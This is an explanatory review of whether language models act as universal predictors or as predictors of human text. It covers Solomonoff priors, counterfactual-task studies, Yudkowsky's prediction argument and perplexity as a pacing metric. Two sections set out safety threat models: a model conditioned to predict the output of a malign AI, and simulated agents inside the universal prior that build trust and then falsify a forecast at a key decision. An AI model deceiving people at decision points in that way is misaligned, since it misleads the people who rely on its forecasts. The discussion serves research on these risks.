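The opposing view starts from the result that the ideal network is a mixture over whatever produced the training text. That mixture gives no weight to a source that people never write about. If no document begins with a given string, the mixture gives that string a probability of zero, and its prediction for the next symbol is undefined because it requires dividing zero by zero. Log loss therefore doesn't constrain what the model predicts after such a string. On this view, a model's generality is limited to the range of human text, and anything it predicts correctly outside that range is a by-product of its architecture and training.

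### Text as a universal prior for some machine

We could try to reconcile the two views by treating the distribution of internet text as a universal prior for a suitable reference machine. Wyeth, who tested GPT-2 on the outputs of random programs, considers this a stretch. The trouble is that a similar statement is true of almost any predictor.

To see why, take a trained language model and a plain universal machine, and choose a password of a trillion bits. Build a new machine that reads a trillion bits of input and compares them with the password. If they match, it runs the rest of the input as an ordinary program. Otherwise it uses the rest to sample text from the language model. The new machine is universal, because it can run any program once it has the password. Its universal prior is

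(1 − 2^-N) × the model's probability + 2^-N × M, where N is a trillion

This prior makes nearly the same forecasts as the model on any text that the model predicts with a total loss well below a trillion bits. The construction would also work with a table of letter frequencies in place of the model, so the existence of such a machine is no evidence that a model can learn anything new.

The usual bound on the effect of switching machines doesn't help either. A model with about 60 billion 16-bit weights takes up roughly a trillion bits, and a plain machine might need that many to imitate a machine with the model built in. Guessing evenly among a vocabulary of 2^17 tokens loses 17 bits per token, or 17 million bits over a context of a million tokens. The bound is nearly 60,000 times as large, so it doesn't constrain predictions within the context. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* notes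 that priors based on different machines converge as the data grow, but here that could take tens of billions of tokens.

### A universal prior that has read the internet

Wyeth prefers to compare a language model to a universal prior conditioned on background knowledge. Unlike changing the universal machine, conditioning can eliminate programs completely. A commenter doubted that knowledge of the internet would eliminate any, but later conceded that it might.

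For a finite body of text b, the elimination matters less than it seems. Conditioning removes every program whose output doesn't begin with b. But for each program p, it keeps a longer one that prints b and then runs p. The longer program needs about K(b) extra bits to print b, and nearly all of this cancels, because every surviving program had to account for b too. For any new string x,

loss of the conditioned prior on x ≤ loss of M on x + K(length of b) + c

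where c is a constant that depends on the machine. If b has 100 trillion bits, writing down its length takes at most about 60 bits. A Solomonoff inductor that had read the whole internet would therefore do almost as well on a completely unfamiliar sequence as one that had read nothing. (Young's hierarchical version, which learns the reference machine from documents, never rules a program out either.)

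Comparing a language model with a conditioned prior is therefore far more informative than comparing it with an arbitrary machine. If the model closely approximated the conditioned prior, unfamiliar rules would add a limited number of bits to its prediction loss, after which it would follow them as reliably as familiar ones.

### Probable and improbable answers

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested whether language models do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. A shift cipher, for example, moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "stay" into "fgnl". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages that were probable sentences but only 13 percent of those that were improbable strings of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for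 Large Language Models* (2025). When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 but 17 percent when it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

A Bayesian predictor of text would make such mistakes if its calculations were unreliable. Suppose its decoding favours the right message over a more natural one by 10 to 1, but the natural message is 100 times as common in text. The combined odds are then 10 to 1 in favour of the wrong message. A universal prior conditioned on internet text would also favour natural sentences at first. But the coded message and the shift determine the answer, so a predictor that calculated correctly would still get it right. The errors therefore show both a strong prior over human text and weak calculation.

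If weak calculation is part of the cause, a model should do better when it writes out its reasoning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests with a preview version of o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. The model decoded 92 percent of the most probable messages and 47 percent of the least probable. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the 45-point gap between them is no smaller than GPT-4's gap of 38 points.

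Task rarity affected o1 much less than it affected earlier models. Earlier models were much better at some common tasks than at rare variants of them, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. On acronyms, o1 scored 100 percent on the common version and 99.9 percent on the rare one. The differences reappeared when McCoy and colleagues made the examples harder. o1 was less accurate at sorting words into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order when all the words began with "i", and less accurate on ciphers with a shift of 12 than on those with the more common shift of 13 when the message was improbable. Even where accuracy was equal, o1 wrote far more reasoning for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks.

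Better instructions also help. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the ones people use most, and worse on others. In the paper's own method, a model works out a strategy for the task and turns it into instructions. This helped most on the uncommon shifts, possibly because the instructions explained how to wrap from Z back to A. The models were therefore weak on rare shifts at least partly because they failed to carry out a procedure they could follow when prompted.

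None of these tests measures the prior separately from the calculation. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes a way to do that with Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, two families of open models. The models choose a shift for a string of random letters. Since the string contains no hidden message, all 26 shifts are equally plausible, and any consistent preference must come from the model.

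### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Another kind of experiment keeps the task but changes its rules. In base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, 75 + 48 is 134, because each carry is worth nine instead of ten. A program that adds in base 10 needs only a small change to add in base 9, so the two rules are almost equally complex, but base 10 is much more common in text.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested language models on two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, and on altered versions of other tasks. The researchers also asked each model which number follows a given one, to check that it understood the base. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) reports that performance fell consistently and substantially, even though the models understood the instructions. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), the study tested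 GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks. The study found some abstract ability, but also a frequent reliance on narrow procedures that transfer poorly.

The altered version of a task may be harder for reasons unrelated to the rule. Other researchers had tested analogies such as "a b c is to a b d as i j k is to what?" with a shuffled alphabet, and language models did worse. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) attributes this to difficulty with counting. To find the next letter in an unfamiliar alphabet, a model has to locate a position in a list, and models did this badly unless they could run code. This is a fair objection to the analogy tests, but poor counting is still a shortcoming in a universal predictor, since a short program can count.

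Reasoning models have closed part of the gap in arithmetic. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models addition and multiplication problems in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of up to ten digits and 32 attempts per problem. Every addition problem in base 10 had at least one correct answer. Multiplication in base 7 was the hardest of the four combinations, even though a ten-digit number is smaller in base 7 than in base 10. On average, 40 percent of these problems were unsolved after all attempts.

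The failures depended heavily on problem length. One DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights failed to solve 6 percent of three-digit multiplications in base 7 and 74 percent of four-digit ones. The models had probably learned the rule but made too many mistakes in long calculations, since a model that had never learned what base 7 means would fail on short problems too. The smallest model got 8 percent of three-digit additions in base 7 right on its first attempt and 98 percent within 32 attempts, so allowing 32 attempts makes the gap look smaller than it would to a user who asks once.

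Programming in obscure languages remained much harder. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems and tested five models on them in different languages. The best models solved all of them in Python. The highest score in an obscure language was 11.2 percent, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, with documentation in the prompt and feedback from the interpreter. GPT-5.4 scored at most 6.2 percent in Brainfuck, the language that Grau-Moya and colleagues adapted for their random programs. GitHub has about 685,000 projects labelled as Python and about 2,000 labelled as Brainfuck.

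This gap is larger than any in the arithmetic tests, but rarity can't explain all of it. The inventors of these languages made them difficult on purpose, and a Python program of a few lines can become hundreds of symbols in Brainfuck. Programmers who knew Python well would struggle with them too. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that both rarity and difficulty contribute. A fairer comparison would use an equally obscure language in which programs are as short and readable as in Python.

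The clearest evidence for the human-writing view comes from a task that needs very little calculation. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) tested language models on rules drawn at random from a set of 78,786. Each rule is a machine with three internal states that reads the letters a, b and c and prints 0 or 1 after every letter. For example, one rule prints 1 whenever the number of a's so far is even. The model saw 30 letters and the first 29 outputs, and had to predict the last output.

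Gupta and colleagues tested language models up to GPT-5. The models did worse than a simple method that finds an earlier occurrence of the last few symbols and copies what followed, whether they answered immediately or reasoned first. A majority vote over all the rules would make at most 16 mistakes on an endless sequence, because every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules. Gupta and colleagues also cite a study in which transformers trained on sequences of this kind learned to predict them better than the copying method does. The architecture can therefore learn the skill, but training on text had not produced it to the same degree.

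These results show that the models learn an unfamiliar rule more slowly than a method with no knowledge of language, though they might catch up if the prompt had more than 29 outputs. This fits Li and Teng's theorem, which allows a predictor with a nearly perfect average to do badly on sources that are rare in its training data. A model could have a general ability to learn from context, as the universal-induction view holds, and still use it much less efficiently where human text is scarce.

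### Choosing what a model predicts

Some safety researchers have built on the idea that a language model predicts documents. If it does, people can control its output by choosing the context. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that this is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. For example, a user might supply the opening of a paper by careful human researchers and let the model predict the rest. The paper also argues that a model trained to predict is less likely to acquire some other goal during training, because prediction is such a simple objective.

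The model may instead predict the output of a malign AI. Suppose it gives a 1 percent chance that an AI wrote a document, and the document contains a solution that an AI would be 1,000 times as likely as a person to produce. The model should then give a probability of about 91 percent to an AI author. Asking for more impressive work means conditioning on something less likely, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* says this always increases the risk. The paper's main remedy is to choose circumstances that make human authors more probable. According to the paper, conditioning will probably be most useful while the model gives a probability well below 50 percent to a malign superintelligence already existing.

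The proposal relies on a strong version of the human-writing view, in which the model accurately predicts what people would write in circumstances that have never occurred. The model's training text can't fully determine those predictions. The experiments with unfamiliar rules are a reason for caution, but they tested whether models could apply a rule, not whether they could predict what an unusual author would write.

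### Agents inside the universal prior

The universal-induction view raises the worry that some of the programs in the Solomonoff prior, M, contain intelligent beings who could manipulate its forecasts. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this argument, and Mark Xu set it out in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

M ignores running time, so a short program can simulate an entire universe. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells with a simple update rule, takes only a few bytes to specify. Xu estimates that specifying the rule, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way to read off an output would take about 16 bytes, with a reasonable range of 10 to 1,000. Intelligent beings in such a universe might work out that someone elsewhere is using M to make decisions. By controlling the output cells, they could predict that person's observations correctly for a long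 time, then give a false forecast when an important decision depends on it.

Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then cheats need not be longer than one that only predicts well, because the beings decide on the cheating themselves and nobody has to write it into the program. They also don't need to predict well everywhere. If they care about only one universe in a billion and one decision in a thousand, concentrating on those cases gives them an advantage of about 40 bits over a program that treats all cases equally.

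Dominance limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. If a program of 1,000 bits describes the true source, the bound still allows about 100 forecasts, anywhere in the sequence, that each assign the true outcome a probability of one in a thousand. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) makes the same point about agents that wait for the right moment.

Wyeth wrote that essay after years of scepticism, having changed position because M has no built-in assumption that a computer or robot inside the world is making the predictions. Under M, the data could just as well come from the middle of a star, so extra bits are needed to specify a location where somebody makes decisions. If beings in another universe simulate only decision-makers, a hypothesis that describes those beings avoids much of that specification, which could offset the bits needed to describe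 their universe. Wyeth now thinks that the argument has no obvious logical flaw. But it requires a lot of the simulators, and the simulation hypothesis becomes less probable each time an important moment passes without interference. Wyeth guesses that M probably isn't malign in practice, and that the argument may not apply to the approximations that a real machine would have to use.

The argument is much weaker for trained language models. No one has shown that they weight hypotheses by program length, and a transformer with about 100 layers can't simulate the history of a universe before each token. In the discussion of Wyeth's essay, one commenter proposes limiting program length and running time, much as Bushnaq's argument does. Another replies that such limits would usually also exclude our own universe as a hypothesis. The search might then settle on a program that is itself an efficient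 learner, possibly with its own goals. For a neural network, that possibility doesn't depend on other universes.

A model might also take the simulators into account without simulating them. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* argues that the reasoning doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. A capable model could consider in ordinary language whether someone is simulating its situation, and act on its conclusion. Another commenter on Wyeth's essay expects the first superintelligent systems to rely on many rules of thumb instead of a single fixed prior, and therefore to reject such arguments for the same reasons people do.

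## Whether perfect prediction of human text would require superhuman intelligence

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that training language models to predict human writing does not limit them to the abilities of the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Language models are trained to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next, which is different from writing something a person might plausibly have written. To predict a nonsense word that someone made up, for example, a model must work out which word that person would pick, even though the person could have picked any.

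The next premise is that some text is far easier to produce than to predict. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, as in "8633 = 89 × 97". The writer chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A predictor that has read only "8633 =" has to find the factors, which could take 24 trial divisions. If the primes have 300 digits each, a laptop can still multiply them almost instantly, but no publicly known method could factor the product in a practical amount of time on existing computers. Yudkowsky's other example is a list of hashes, each followed by the text that produced it. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse.

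The difficulty of prediction depends on the order of the text. If each line gave the factors first, predicting the product would take only multiplication. Tom Shlomi, a commenter on the essay, points out that texts often describe an outcome before the events that led to it.

Yudkowsky also argues that ordinary writing contains many milder cases. The results section of a paper reports what happened in an experiment, and a news story may report something nobody could have foreseen. People spend hours on passages that a model has to predict with one pass through its layers per token. Predicting which mistakes a person will make may also take more understanding than that person has.

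If all this is right, the loss on internet text can keep falling after a model has matched the best human writers. Solomonoff induction is the extreme case because its predictor, M, doesn't penalize programs for long running times. A program that factors numbers by trial division is short, so after enough examples M would predict even 300-digit factors almost perfectly.

Yudkowsky adds that because the training task is different from being a person, and harder, it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking the way people do.

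### From perfect prediction to usable ability

The argument is about perfect prediction. Its conclusion may not hold for the best predictor a real computer could run, the predictor that training produces, or the abilities a user can get out of that predictor.

A perfect predictor gives every possible next token its true probability given the context. It still has log loss wherever the context leaves the next token open. For example, there are about 98 million primes of exactly 32 bits. If a writer picks two of them at random and writes their product followed by the two factors, even a perfect predictor loses about 52 bits on the product, because nothing earlier in the text reveals the choice. It then loses 1 bit on the first factor, because either prime could come first, and nothing on the second.

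With limited computation, the best possible predictor can be much worse than that. It would have to guess on 300-digit primes, as it would on the output of a secure pseudorandom generator. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit describes prediction as a problem of dividing limited computation among many possible predictions, which both people and models have to do. A sensible predictor would use very little of it on lists of random numbers.

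What training produces depends on how much each ability lowers the average loss. An ordinary computer can factor the product of two 32-bit primes in well under a second, so this skill isn't out of reach in principle. A predictor that can't factor and spreads its forecast over all 98 million primes loses about 27 bits on the first factor, compared with 1 bit for a predictor that can. Factoring therefore saves about 26 bits. If one token in a billion begins such a factor, mastering the skill lowers the average loss by

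26 / 1,000,000,000 = 2.6 × 10^-8 bits per token

Saving a thousandth of a bit on one token in every thousand would reduce the loss by nearly 40 times as much. Gradient descent also relies on small improvements, but a network that has learned part of a factoring method may predict no better than one that has learned none of it.

M's posterior weights depend on total loss, so M would respond very differently to the same data. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens would contain 10,000 of these factors, and the ability to factor would reduce total loss by 260,000 bits. If a factoring program takes 5,000 bits to write, the reduction exceeds the program's length after about 200 examples. A network could never learn to factor and still come very close to the minimum average loss, which is the weakness that Li and Teng's bound for rare sources describes.

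A model may not use an ability it has, even when asked to. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, titotal argues that a future model trained on every human chess game would need a brilliant understanding of chess to predict the world champion's moves, but would use that understanding to play like the champion, whom chess engines easily beat. Shlomi replies that game records sometimes name the winner before listing the moves, so a user could begin the prompt with "White wins" and get better play from White.

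Naming the winner makes strong moves more likely in the predicted text, but only up to a point. Suppose players find the strong move half the time, and win 60 percent of the games in which they find it and 40 percent of those in which they don't. The strong move then appears in 60 percent of the games they win, compared with 50 percent of all games. A move that no human player would ever make still has a probability of zero, whether or not the winner is named.

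### Replies to the argument

Kulveit agrees that training on text prediction doesn't limit a model to human-level ability, but thinks much of Yudkowsky's reasoning is wrong. Some predictions would require superhuman abilities, but Kulveit argues that this doesn't determine what a particular model will learn, just as a strong incentive to predict winning lottery numbers doesn't make people good at it.

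A later commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* replies that the essay needs only the modest premise that a model at the human level can still lower its loss by getting better. That premise is true, and it is enough to refute the idea of a ceiling at the human level. Factoring and hashes illustrate the point, but they are the cases where training has the least signal to learn from. News is a better example because each small improvement in judgement lowers the loss a little. A model that raises its probability for the real outcome from 60 to 70 percent saves 0.22 bits.

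Human error is weaker evidence than it seems that perfect prediction requires superhuman intelligence. Kulveit observes that the simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to run the process that causes it. For example, a child who forgets to carry will write 47 + 38 = 75, and a predictor can get the same result by adding without carrying, never working out that the answer is 85. Random mistakes are more like lottery numbers, which greater intelligence doesn't help predict.

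Paul Christiano compares the training task to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see an encrypted copy of your opponent's move before choosing yours. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption. But a player with no skill can win a third of the games, so it would be odd to credit someone who does that with succeeding at a very hard game. Similarly, the difficulty of perfect prediction doesn't measure the ability of a model whose predictions are far from perfect.

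Christiano agrees that a good enough predictor would be much smarter than a person, and asks where a model's useful reasoning comes from before that point. A model can forecast the outcome of a news story directly, or it can predict what a person would write while thinking the question through and adopt the conclusion. If the written reasoning gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people take. Christiano expects AI to transform the world well before models are so good that copying these steps no longer helps, so how much each method contributes is an empirical question.

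Kulveit also objects to the claim that the training task is harder than being a person. One theory holds that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input, and *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* calls minimising prediction error the brain's core function. Predicting sensory input perfectly would be as open-ended as predicting the internet perfectly, since what physicists see includes data from particle colliders. Yudkowsky is therefore comparing perfect performance at predicting text with ordinary human performance at predicting sensory input.

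Yudkowsky answered that the claim was only that human ability isn't enough to solve the text task. That is correct, but it does little to show that models won't think like people, because human ability isn't enough to predict the senses perfectly either. Any difference in thinking would have to come from the data and the architecture. Kulveit's *Bridging Predictive Minds* identifies one possible source, which is that language models lack an animal's tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the results.

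Scott Alexander also compares models with brains in the 2026 essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, but someone doing arithmetic isn't thinking about reproduction. Training likewise shapes a model to predict the next token, but its internal workings need not look like guessing words from their frequencies. Alexander cites research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents quantities such as the current position in the line as points on curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. This is good evidence that a next-token predictor can do more than look up which tokens tend to follow which. Alexander likens the curves to doughnut-shaped patterns in brain cells that track location, but a resemblance at that level is weak evidence that models and people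 reason alike.

Yudkowsky closes by denying that GPTs are simulators, a term that the pseudonymous writer janus had proposed in 2022. In the simulator picture, a language model is like the laws of physics. Sampling one token after another produces a text that unfolds as the world does under those laws, and the model governs the characters along with everything else in the text. A very capable model can therefore portray an incapable person, so one character's limits are a poor guide to the model's.

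Yudkowsky objects that playing a speaker is easier than working out exactly who is speaking. For a Bayesian mixture over authors, this would mean that finding the posterior weights is harder than making each author's forecast. That may well be right, but it doesn't conflict with janus's view, since a simulation in this sense is just repeated sampling from a predictor. The fairest criticism of the title *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* comes from a reviewer, who notes that the essay establishes that the training task is prediction, but that a task doesn't determine what kind of system training will produce.

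### Models that outdo people

On average, language models have predicted text better than people for years. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on the accuracy of their top guess and, in a separate experiment, on perplexity. People did worse on both than even relatively small models such as GPT3-Ada. People rarely practise guessing tokens or assigning probabilities to them, which may explain some of the gap.

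The result also shows that a model can be superhuman at predicting text and still be far less capable than a person at almost anything people would pay for, as GPT3-Ada was. This can happen because log loss counts every token equally, and most tokens are routine. If a model does half a bit better than a person on each of 99 routine tokens and 20 bits worse on one that takes careful reasoning, it is still 29.5 bits ahead over the 100 tokens.

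In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) looked for models that outperform the people they learned from. They trained transformers on online chess games between players rated below a chosen cutoff. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached a rating of around 1500, but only at a low sampling temperature, which makes the most likely moves even more likely.

Suppose every player finds the best move 60 percent of the time, and the mistakes are scattered over many other moves. A model that predicts these players perfectly gives the best move a probability of 60 percent. It plays as well as they do if we sample from its forecasts at temperature 1, but it plays the best move every time at temperature 0, where we always take its likeliest move.

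The effect works like a majority vote, so it fails when most players make the same mistake. It also depends on variety in the games. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them in the same way. A rating of 1500 is far below those of the best human players. Lowering the temperature makes the model worse at predicting its training games, because it no longer gives the players' mistakes the right probability, so the extra strength came from how the researchers used the model's predictions.

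By 2026, AI systems were solving open mathematical problems, including the OEIS conjectures in Adamczewski's benchmark. These successes don't show whether predicting human text leads to superhuman ability, because developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct answer even if no person would have written it. The systems also search through many attempts, using a proof checker to catch errors. Prediction may still have contributed a lot, since reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model. The reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay remarked in 2024 that the question of what a model trained only to predict human text could do had already become academic.

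### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, during an argument about how to slow AI development safely, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The post calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ", as *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports.

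Pachocki published the log-perplexity, or average log loss per token, of 13 OpenAI models. Cotra and Denain (2026) write in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the test data were unseen material from OpenAI's own codebase. They calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic with its own loss curve. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it takes no account of reinforcement learning. A Japanese summary of the reply, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), sets the losses of some OpenAI models beside their scores on an index of capability:

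| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses are almost the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. Better prediction seems to have helped GPT-4.5, which scores 10 points above GPT-4o, although the two models may differ in other ways. Their losses differ by only 0.028 per token, but in the example above, learning to factor numbers would lower a model's loss by less than a millionth of that. An ability that affects average loss as little as factoring does would not show up in these figures.

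*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later stages of training. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3. The article also quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't claim to know what they will be.

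Comparing models from different companies is even harder. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. A sentence with a total loss of 60 bits has a loss of 3 bits per token if it is split into 20 tokens, and 2 bits if it is split into 30. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this problem, but it would not prevent deliberate manipulation. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z, and that its perplexity would be infinite. They still think a limit on perplexity would be worthwhile if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

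Another difficulty that Larsen and colleagues list, and that Pachocki acknowledges, is that nobody knows how much loss a perfect predictor would still have on the test data. If this floor is 0.60, a fall from 0.90 to 0.70 removes two thirds of the avoidable loss, but if it is 0.30, the same fall removes only a third. Even if we knew the exact floor, we would not know which abilities a model would need to remove the rest of the avoidable loss. That loss could come from problems that no programmer can solve, or from programmers' habits in naming variables.
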